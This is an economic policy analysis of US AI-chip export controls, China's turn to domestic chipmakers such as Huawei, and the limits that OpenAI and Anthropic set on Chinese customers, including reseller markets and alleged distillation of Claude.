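In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to regulate access to AI chips worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the rule's three tiers of countries in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Close allies could buy advanced chips with almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, were already unable to buy them. All other countries were in a middle tier with quotas.

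Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100e between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. A company there could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Large cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed the quotas, but they could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. According to TechSpot, the rule would also have treated leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers abroad as a violation.

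The top tier resembled a customs union with a common external tariff. Chips could go to any ally in it because the US government trusted them all to keep the chips out of China. It did not trust countries in the middle tier to do so, and quotas limited how much could leak through any one of them. Malaysia's imports of graphics processors in April 2025 alone were equivalent to roughly 80,000 chips, more than its quota for three years. Some of those might have been exempt, since BIS did not count chips for the most trusted cloud companies against a country's quota.

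Members of a customs union negotiate their common tariff, however, whereas Washington drew up the tiers alone. It put Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland in the middle tier, along with India, which was large enough to use up its quota quickly. Governments in poorer countries could see the quotas as permanent, because the rule gave no clear path to the top tier. American companies wanted to sell more chips abroad, and some argued that foreign customers would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers.

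Carnegie also thought the rule was too loose in places. The allowance of 1,700 H100s a year applied to each company, so ten shell companies could have collected 17,000 without a licence. Carnegie still recommended keeping the tiers, but with more countries in the top one and a lower allowance in the middle one.

In May 2025, shortly before most of the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that restated the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had. The replacement came in November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

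### What the new rule requires

BIS published the replacement rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. The rule was meant to stop firms from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export control.

Under the first main provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips going to a company headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

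The other applies worldwide and depends on who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, wherever its own office is. The fullest account is the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

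"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Diffusion Rule's quotas confirm this conversion. The law firm Perkins Coie equates a country's quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. Because the data-centre limit counts performance, not chips, only a little over 300 of the newer B200s are enough to reach it.

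This limit is low for developers of the largest models, who need tens of thousands of chips. But a military laboratory that needs a few hundred could rent them without the data centre exceeding the limit, if the centre had few other Chinese customers and no other restriction applied to the laboratory.

An operator could try to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, so the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Ten linked sites with 500 H100s each for Chinese customers count as 5,000 H100s and need a licence. Ten separate sites of the same size wouldn't need one, but a developer would struggle to train one large model across them because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Running a finished model for users is easier to divide because each site can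 answer its own requests, so the definition limits training more than everyday use.

Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027, or they may "face future export restrictions". Losing access to future chips is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy new Nvidia chips every year, as a similar threat was to TSMC, but a company that depends on one Chinese customer for its income might prefer to keep that customer. BIS also made claims about the legality of earlier rentals that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, so operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may have to defend old contracts.

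The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. This spares a large and fairly harmless business, but it also makes compliance harder to check. A customer can use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and a company that rents out whole machines may not be able to tell the difference.

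### The customer's nationality

The new rule depends on how a chip will be used, whereas rules of origin depend on a good's past. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and leases them to a Chinese developer two years later, the change of use can require a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale from America. The operator therefore has to keep checking its customers for as long as the chips are in service.

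The rule applies a kind of origin test to customers, since a data centre has to establish who ultimately owns a tenant. Chinese developers could respond with the equivalent of token local work, by setting up companies with Singaporean directors or renting through a local middleman. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which should include the middleman's customer, but only if the operator knows who that is.

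BIS also doesn't apply its usual 25% threshold for American content here, so a company can't avoid the rule by building American chips into a foreign-made server, even if the chips make up a small share of the server's value.

### Rentals and chips may move elsewhere

In 2025, Carnegie predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smugglers to India, Latin America or other parts of Asia. A similar shift had followed earlier controls. In 2023, the United States restricted sales to Central Asia and the Middle East, partly because it feared that chips would be sent on to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Brazil's place on the new list suggests that officials share the concern about Latin America.

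The prediction still seems sound for smuggled chips. A front company in a sixth country doesn't need one of the new country licences, and it can deceive its suppliers about the final buyer. BIS has said it may use import restrictions, new licence rules or blacklisting in response to countries that tolerate evasion, but these penalties would come after the chips had been smuggled.

Large rentals are different because the worldwide provision applies wherever the customer rents. A Chinese developer that moves from Malaysia to India still faces the licence requirement. This provision is the closest the United States has come to a common external tariff on computing for China, and unlike the Diffusion Rule, it does not affect most other trade.

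The rule may not cover data centres in the United States, though. Its requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys a chip and installs it in Virginia does none of these, so Chinese customers can apparently still rent it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese firms to consider data centres in the United States instead. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would cover rentals both abroad and in the United States by treating remote access as an export. It would also let BIS punish cloud companies that don't check their customers.

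If Chinese firms rented computing in Virginia instead of Malaysia, American officials could inspect the operator's records and order it to cut off a customer, which would be difficult abroad. This could be acceptable to a government that mainly wants to be able to stop Chinese firms later, but it would not help one that wants them to have less compute now.

### Who will check the data centres

Carnegie doubted in 2025 that the Commerce and State Departments could handle thousands of licence decisions, and BIS already has few people to enforce its rules. It must now also process applications for five more countries and for data centres worldwide. Exempting American companies reduces the number of applications, but the remaining ones come from the operators BIS knows least about.

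Data centres are nevertheless easier to supervise than smugglers, because one with thousands of chips is a large building with an electricity contract, and its owner knows who pays to use the chips. Identifying a customer who hides behind another company is harder, and the rule only applies to suppliers who have "knowledge" of the use.

Early reactions suggest that large firms, at least, expect the rule to work. Days before the rule's publication, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad (Bot Mutiny, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers bought machines early for the same reason in 2023. A machine keeps working after the rules change, but a reserved rental above the limit needs a licence after 90 days, no matter how early the customer signed.

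By the end of November, Reuters was reporting delays at two Chinese developers. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next main model. Moonshot AI warned that losing access to chips abroad could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to a later Reuters report in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Developers have an obvious reason to blame a late model on the US rule, and two weeks is too short to measure the rule's effect. Still, these reports would be surprising if alternatives to chips abroad were cheap and plentiful.

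### What the host countries lose

Southeast Asian governments wanted the data centres for jobs, tax revenue and a place in the AI industry. The region's market for computing-centre services reached $8.7 billion in 2025, according to CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, which expected it to exceed $10 billion in 2026. Some of that growth depended on Chinese tenants. On the day the rule took effect, Alibaba told investors that it might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, which also covers other regions.

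The governments' first responses were cautious. Singapore said it did not condone companies that used its name to get around other countries' laws, and it began discussing the details with Washington. Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centres. These countries have other customers to protect, and Nvidia's chips are worth more to them than any one tenant.

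The exemption for American companies makes the burden uneven. Suppose a Malaysian operator can supply a unit of computing for 100 and an American company in Malaysia can supply it for 105. If licence delays and paperwork add 10 to the Malaysian operator's costs, its price rises to 110, and a local bank with no connection to China will choose the American company and pay 5 more than before. The rule is meant to stop trade deflection, but here it causes trade diversion in Viner's sense, much like the North American ketchup rule.

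Supporters can reply that favouring American companies serves security, because they are easier to inspect and punish. That justifies lighter checks on them, but honest Malaysian operators still face the same burden. A quick licence for those with a good record would reduce it.

### The turn to Chinese chips

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to the Reuters report. Tencent is considering moving as much as half. Lau expects all Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run. If they do, the rule will have caused trade diversion, shifting demand from rented computing abroad to China's chipmakers and giving them customers and money to improve their products. Beijing, which has called the rule "economic coercion", was already encouraging Chinese firms to do without American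 chips.

The same rule also makes the substitute harder to produce. It tightened the checks on chips that foreign factories make for Chinese designers, and TSMC reportedly suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and steered them towards much older processes. In the three-country model, the United States has raised the costs of both rerouting and switching. Chinese designers can still use Chinese factories, so the rule's effect on the substitute's supply depends largely on how quickly those factories improve.

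*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the amount of compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent, under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and also withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

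| Policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the lead in 2027, from the 6 times that Rhodium expects without it to 12 times. If rented chips are a third of China's compute, as the Institute for Progress figure suggests, losing all of them would raise the lead from 6 to 9 times. The rest of the increase, from 9 to 12 times, would have to come from less smuggling and the loss of H200s.

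For any given growth in Chinese production, enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. But critics of the controls argue that enforcement makes fast growth more likely by forcing Chinese firms to buy at home. If enforcement accounted for the whole difference between slow and fast growth, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. That is an extreme assumption, since China has pushed for self-reliance under both loose and tight controls, and its factories need machines as well as orders to increase production.

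Rhodium describes a dispute over whether AI that can build its own successors would give the first country to develop it a decisive lead. People who expect this within a year or two care most about the 2027 column, where enforcement clearly helps, while those who expect AI to develop more gradually care more about how much Chinese chipmaking grows.

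## The H20 and H200 chips and the growth of China's own suppliers

The United States banned sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, to China and later allowed them again, so the two chips can be used to test whether restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking. If a ban drives Chinese buyers to domestic chips, sales should move towards Huawei and other Chinese makers when the ban starts, and back to Nvidia when it ends.

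Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. To stay within the new limits, Nvidia gave the chip only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. But the H20 has high memory bandwidth, meaning it moves data quickly between its memory and its processing units. This matters more for inference (running a finished model for users) than for training. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference, although it counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents (H100e).

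### Two chips banned and allowed again

Chinese firms had bought about 1.5 million H20s (some 224,000 H100e) by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence. Orders then froze. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in person and warned that the company would lose $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia announced that it would receive licences to resume sales.

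Smuggling continued during the ban. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter of 2025, and it argues that losing the H20 gave Chinese firms more reason to buy on the black market. This is plausible, but the $1 billion figure is not evidence of an increase. At roughly $17,000 per H100e plus the smugglers' usual markup of 50% to 100%, $1 billion buys between 29,000 and 39,000 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that 312,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, an average of 78,000 a quarter, so the reported sum is below average. The most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which has about 17 times the H20's arithmetic power, and many of its buyers would probably have wanted it even with the H20 on sale.

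After the ban ended, Chinese officials discouraged firms from buying the H20, and they were stricter about the H200. In December 2025, President Trump cleared the H200 for approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of each sale. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring them into the United States and pay a 25% tariff before shipping them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

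In the terms of the three-country model, B's government had replaced its ban with a 25% tax and kept the revenue. Smugglers' markups were higher than 25%, so licensed chips should have been cheaper than smuggled ones even if Nvidia passed the whole tax on to its customers.

Yet few licensed chips arrived. By May 2026, the United States had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but China's National Development and Reform Commission also had to approve each purchase. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* cites a Financial Times report from August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 chips. The United States had allowed each company up to 100,000. Chinese regulators steered most of the remaining chips to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

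By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these chips held nearly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. They would have added almost a third to China's total compute at that date, which Epoch AI estimates was the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s.

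On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200s to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ended 25 October, about 2% of its reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. At about $34,000 each, that is roughly 70,000 chips, so that quarter's sales can account for only a small part of the Hong Kong stock.

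### When the buyer's government also restricts imports

In the three-country model, A's buyers can import B's chip if B's government lets them. But China's government had its own reason to keep the H200 out. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

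When two governments limit the same trade, the stricter limit determines how much gets through. Ten American allowances of 100,000 chips each would total 1 million. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that China's approvals might total fewer than 200,000. On those figures, the United States could have doubled its allowances, or cut them to 300,000 in total, without changing the number of chips that entered China. The leakage rate therefore shouldn't count the 800,000 chips between the two limits as supply that the United States withheld.

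Prices in China suggest what the import limit cost buyers. In late October, an eight-chip H200 server was on offer there for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Higher prices worldwide might explain some of the rise, but hundreds of thousands of H200s sat unused across the border. Traders also brought in small quantities by indirect routes. At least some of this was trade deflection around China's own import limit, since the United States had already licensed the largest Chinese buyers.

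According to The Information, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited quantities of the H200 for training but should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. In effect, the government let in the American chip for the work that Chinese chips did worst and kept much of the remaining demand for domestic suppliers.

### Who gained the sales

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main results of the research company IDC's shipment estimates for the first half of 2026. The approximate figures below are calculated from the article's percentages.

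| Supplier | Share, first half of 2026 | Chips shipped | Chips shipped a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 | about 1.2 million |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 | more than 300,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 | not given |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 | not given |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 | not given |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 | not given |

Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC follows shipped more than the year before. For Cambricon, 100,000 chips in six months is a lot, since ChinaTalk estimated that the company had sold about 170,000 in its whole history. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the Chinese makers' combined share at over half. That fits IDC's figures if smaller Chinese companies accounted for at least a few of the remaining 19 percentage points.

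The two largest sellers describe the market differently. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to zero. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). These claims and IDC's 34% share for Nvidia may not measure the same thing. IDC did not say which products it counted in the 34%, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huang may have meant only the advanced chips that Nvidia itself sells to China, and Xu was speaking three months after IDC's period ended.

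By number of chips, Huawei replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. But the chips differ in computing power. If the missing Nvidia chips were all H20s, they would have supplied about 80,000 H100e. By ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about a third of the computing power of an H100, and its newer 910C has about three-quarters. The extra 270,000 Huawei chips would then supply between 91,000 and 207,000 H100e, depending on the mix, so the leakage rate would be over 100%.

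For inference, the H20 is worth far more than 0.15 of an H100. If an H20 counts as one H100 and a 910C as 0.6 of one, a figure from tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, then Huawei replaced only about 30% of the loss. Both replacement rates are also too high to the extent that Huawei would have grown without a ban.

ChinaTalk estimated that all the domestic AI chips sold to date had the computing power of about 904,000 H100s, of which Huawei supplied roughly three-quarters. The total was about twice the computing power of all the AI chips China had bought legally from abroad. The estimate uses the makers' advertised performance, which ChinaTalk doubts the chips always achieve.

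### Whether a ban hands the market to Huawei

Huang has repeatedly argued that American restrictions force Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country". Any order that Nvidia has to refuse can go to a competitor and help pay for its research. Huang has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it could still be right.

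The argument is perhaps strongest for software. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that the company has improved for more than fifteen years. Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, twelve years after CUDA, and developers often complain that it crashes and is poorly documented. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert code written for CUDA. Each conversion reveals faults that Huawei can fix, which makes the next customer's conversion easier. A company that has already converted its code also has less reason to go back to Nvidia.

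Critics of this argument reply that Huawei can't sell chips it can't make. SMIC makes most of Huawei's chips and cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Blablová and Rahman report that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC's 7-nanometre production line work, compared with 90% at TSMC. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, and export controls restrict China's access to it. If Huawei already sells everything it can produce, banning Nvidia lets it raise its prices but doesn't give it more chips to sell in the short run. The higher prices are another revenue transfer, which Huawei might spend on new capacity that takes years to build.

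The price of H200 servers tripled. If Chinese factories could easily have made more chips, those chips should have taken up the demand that Nvidia could not meet. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. At its early 2026 pace, Huawei would need about two and a half years to ship that many chips. Like the Chinese chipmakers that bought ASML's older machines, these buyers chose a worse product from the same supplier. Their orders suggest that supply limited Chinese chipmakers more than demand did in 2026, though companies might have wanted Nvidia's cards for their software even if Ascend chips had been plentiful.

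An older price comparison leads to the same uncertainty. The Ascend 910B cost about $16,000 and the H100 about $44,000 at release. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 took 2.6 of Huawei's chips, or about $42,000. If Huawei's chips had been as easy to use and available in whatever quantity buyers wanted, the tariff equivalent of banning the H100 would have been roughly zero. But buyers paid smugglers' markups for Nvidia chips, so Huawei's chips must have been scarce, hard to use, or both. Scarcity would support the critics, while difficulty of use would support Nvidia's claim that CUDA is an advantage worth protecting.

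Huawei's supply seems able to grow quickly, since its shipments nearly doubled in a year, but some of that growth probably came from Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that, after the controls began, TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies (pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) for companies secretly acting for Huawei. TSMC says it followed all the rules, and it has stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese company for which it officially made the dies.

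A 910C contains two of these dies, so the 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would have used about 1.9 million. TSMC could have made nearly all of them, although SMIC certainly made some, and faulty or unused dies would reduce TSMC's share. Even so, some of what looks like diversion to a Chinese supplier was also deflection, because Taiwanese silicon reached Huawei through front companies. Continued growth after this stock runs out would be much better evidence of what Chinese factories can do.

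The episode is an imperfect test of Nvidia's argument because China's government was protecting its chipmakers at the same time. If it reserves most inference work for Chinese chips even when the H200 is legal, those chipmakers get the customers with or without an American ban. Nvidia's supporters could answer that American controls convinced Beijing it couldn't rely on imports. The controls probably did strengthen Beijing's resolve, but China's national AI plan had already named hardware as a weakness in 2017, before the main controls.

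Chinese buyers have switched to domestic chips much less for training than for inference. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad. By mid-2025, Huawei had trained its own published models on several thousand chips at a time, whereas the largest American training runs used far more. ByteDance and Tencent had said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training.

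### How temporary diversion can become permanent

In Viner's example, A's buyers would go back to B as soon as A restored the tariff on C's goods, but they might stay with C if it had become a better producer in the meantime. The infant-industry argument, which John Stuart Mill accepted in 1848 as a possible case for a temporary tariff, relies on the same kind of improvement. A new industry's costs are high because it lacks experience, but it can't gain experience while established foreign companies undersell it. Protection gives it customers while it learns. Mill required that the industry eventually survive without protection, and Charles Bastable later added that the eventual benefits should exceed the cost of protecting it.

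Suppose an Nvidia chip costs 100 and enough Chinese chips to do the same work cost 160. The Chinese cost falls by 20% each time the maker doubles its cumulative output. With free trade, nobody buys the Chinese chips and their cost stays at 160. Under a ban, buyers have to use them, and the cost falls to 128 after one doubling, 102 after two and 82 after three. If the ban ends after the first doubling, buyers return to Nvidia. If it ends after the third, they keep buying Chinese chips, so the diversion outlasts the ban.

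Nvidia improves its chips too. If its cost for the same work falls by 10% during each doubling, the Chinese maker needs four doublings to catch up instead of slightly more than two. Chinese chips had about a third of the arithmetic power of the best Western ones in 2025, up from roughly a tenth in 2018. The memory bandwidth of Chinese chips was growing by about 24% a year and that of Western chips by 13%, although the controls on advanced memory may slow the Chinese makers down.

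Each doubling also takes longer than the last unless yearly output grows. ChinaTalk counts about 1.25 million Huawei Ascend chips in total. At Huawei's early 2026 pace of about 1.1 million a year, doubling that total would take roughly 13 months, and doubling it again would take another 26. A ban of a few months, like the one on the H20, is too short for much learning of this kind. Controls that last several years allow time for more, especially if Chinese output keeps rising.

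The limits on Chinese production weaken the infant-industry effect of an American ban, though. A factory already running at full capacity gains no extra experience when demand rises. SMIC can still learn from the chips it makes, and the gains could be large. Raising the share of working chips from 50% to 90% would yield 80% more of them from the same number of silicon wafers. But an American ban would contribute little to this learning, because the factory would have been just as busy without it.

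Software is different, because what Huawei learns depends on who uses its chips and for what. If Tencent has enough Nvidia chips for training, it can use its Ascend chips only for inference, which is simpler, and many of CANN's faults may go undiscovered. Without Nvidia chips, its engineers have to make training work on the Ascends, and Huawei can pass their improvements on to other customers. A ban could therefore improve Chinese software even in a year when it doesn't increase Chinese chip output. Blablová and Rahman expected in July 2025 that closing the gap in software and supply chains would take years, and that Chinese developers would prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

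The 25% payment on the H200 protects Chinese suppliers less. If buyers pay all of it, Nvidia's chip costs them 125 in the example, and the Chinese maker can match that price after little more than one doubling. Buyers also have to consider whether they can get more Nvidia chips next year. The United States blocked the H20 and allowed it again within four months, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 less than a year after President Trump cleared it. A company that expects more such interruptions may pay to convert its software even while Nvidia's chips are still cheaper.

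## OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on users in China

The American AI developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, refuse customers in China as a matter of company policy. OpenAI began enforcing this strictly in 2024, and Anthropic widened its ban in 2025. Chinese models have since become some of the most heavily used in the world. Much of that growth has come from customers whom neither company refuses, so trade diversion caused by these policies can explain at most part of it.

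### From location to ownership

China is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries. According to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*, the company seems to have served API customers in unlisted countries despite this. In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block them. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July and lists North Korea, Iran and Russia among the other countries affected. An OpenAI spokeswoman, quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), spoke of "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions. OpenAI was enforcing an existing policy, and the spokeswoman mentioned neither national security nor lost revenue in the quoted statement.

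Anthropic already excluded customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that the law in those regions can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build applications for hostile militaries or to train competing models.

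Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban might cover.

The US government had made a similar change for chips in November 2023, when it began to require licences for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Anthropic's test needs a threshold, as a rule of origin does. A Singapore company with a 55% Chinese owner cannot use Claude, but one with a 45% Chinese owner may be able to, unless that owner controls it in some other way.

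TRT World describes Anthropic as the first major American AI company to publicly block customers based on their ownership. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore could therefore turn to another American developer that restricts customers only by location. That would also be trade diversion, but an American rival would gain the sale.

### Switching to Chinese developers

BNN Bloomberg reported that after OpenAI's notice in 2024, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their products. In *OpenAI's closed door boost to local LLM developers*, a comment in the state-owned China Daily, Zhang (2024) expected start-ups that had built on OpenAI's API to suffer and Chinese developers to innovate more. Switching models is usually much easier than moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, because the customer sends its requests to a different address, then tests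 the results and adjusts its software.

Customers lose most when the American model was clearly better for their work. Suppose a programming job costs 100 with Claude. A Chinese model does it for 20 but makes more mistakes, which cost 110 in programmers' time to correct. The quality-adjusted cost is 130, so the ban works like a 30% tariff. For a simpler job, such as sorting customers' emails, correcting the mistakes might cost only 5, for a total of 25. The customer would then have chosen the Chinese model even without the ban.

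The limits affected Chinese consumers less, because their government had barred foreign AI services. *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) observes that this ban leaves unmet demand that domestic products can fill. If OpenAI and Anthropic lifted their limits, Chinese developers would still have most of the consumer market.

Chinese companies can add restrictions of their own. In July 2026, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over security concerns. *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the tool had been tracking whether people were using it from China. Anthropic's ownership rule had been in force for ten months by then, so the ban suggests that some Alibaba staff were still using the tool.

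### Access through subsidiaries, clouds and resellers

Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly kept their access too, through deflection. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cites reports that they had used overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of the cloud services. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic depends partly on that company to identify the customer's owners. Anthropic responded by improving its detection and closing accounts around the world.

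Brokers also resell access inside China. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes this market as expanding rapidly in October 2026. Anthropic's action against subsidiaries that summer may have sent some of those subsidiaries' users to brokers, but better models would also have increased demand.

The ability to close resellers' accounts is less of an advantage to a developer in practice than in theory. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one resale network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. A reseller loses very little when an account is closed, much less than a smuggler who loses a shipment of expensive chips.

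Resold access can still be a poor substitute for an ordinary account. The customer can't easily check which model produced an answer, and the reseller may be able to read whatever the customer sends. A company with valuable code might prefer a slightly weaker open-weight model that it can run on its own machines.

### Training competitors on Claude's answers

Some customers want Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude.

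In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and using software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, programming and using software tools |
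| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning and grading answers |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who ran the distillation campaigns, based on technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of distillation on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

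All these counts come from the company making the accusation, which also wants tighter export controls. Lichtenberg (2026) places the February accusation in a longer dispute over the line between fraud and standard practice.

The exchanges involved too little text to matter much as lost sales. If each came to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the three companies collected about 32 billion tokens. OpenRouter, a platform that offers many developers' models through one API, now handles that many in about a minute and a half.

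Distillation can improve the substitute. In the three-country model, the quality of C's chip doesn't depend on how many of B's chips reach A. But a small amount of smuggled access to an AI model can help a rival developer catch up, which benefits everyone who uses the rival's model. A leakage rate of 1% could be enough to train a competitor, so the rate is a poor measure of whether Anthropic's limits prevent distillation.

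Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that people are therefore wrong to take that progress as evidence that chip controls have failed. The counts of exchanges do not establish this, because they measure how much text the developers collected rather than how much it improved their models. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude, at 150,000, yet its models now get more use on OpenRouter than any other company's. DeepSeek could also have learned from other American models, or got unusual value from a few exchanges, but its exchanges with Claude seem unlikely to explain much of its success.

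### Downloads, traffic and spending

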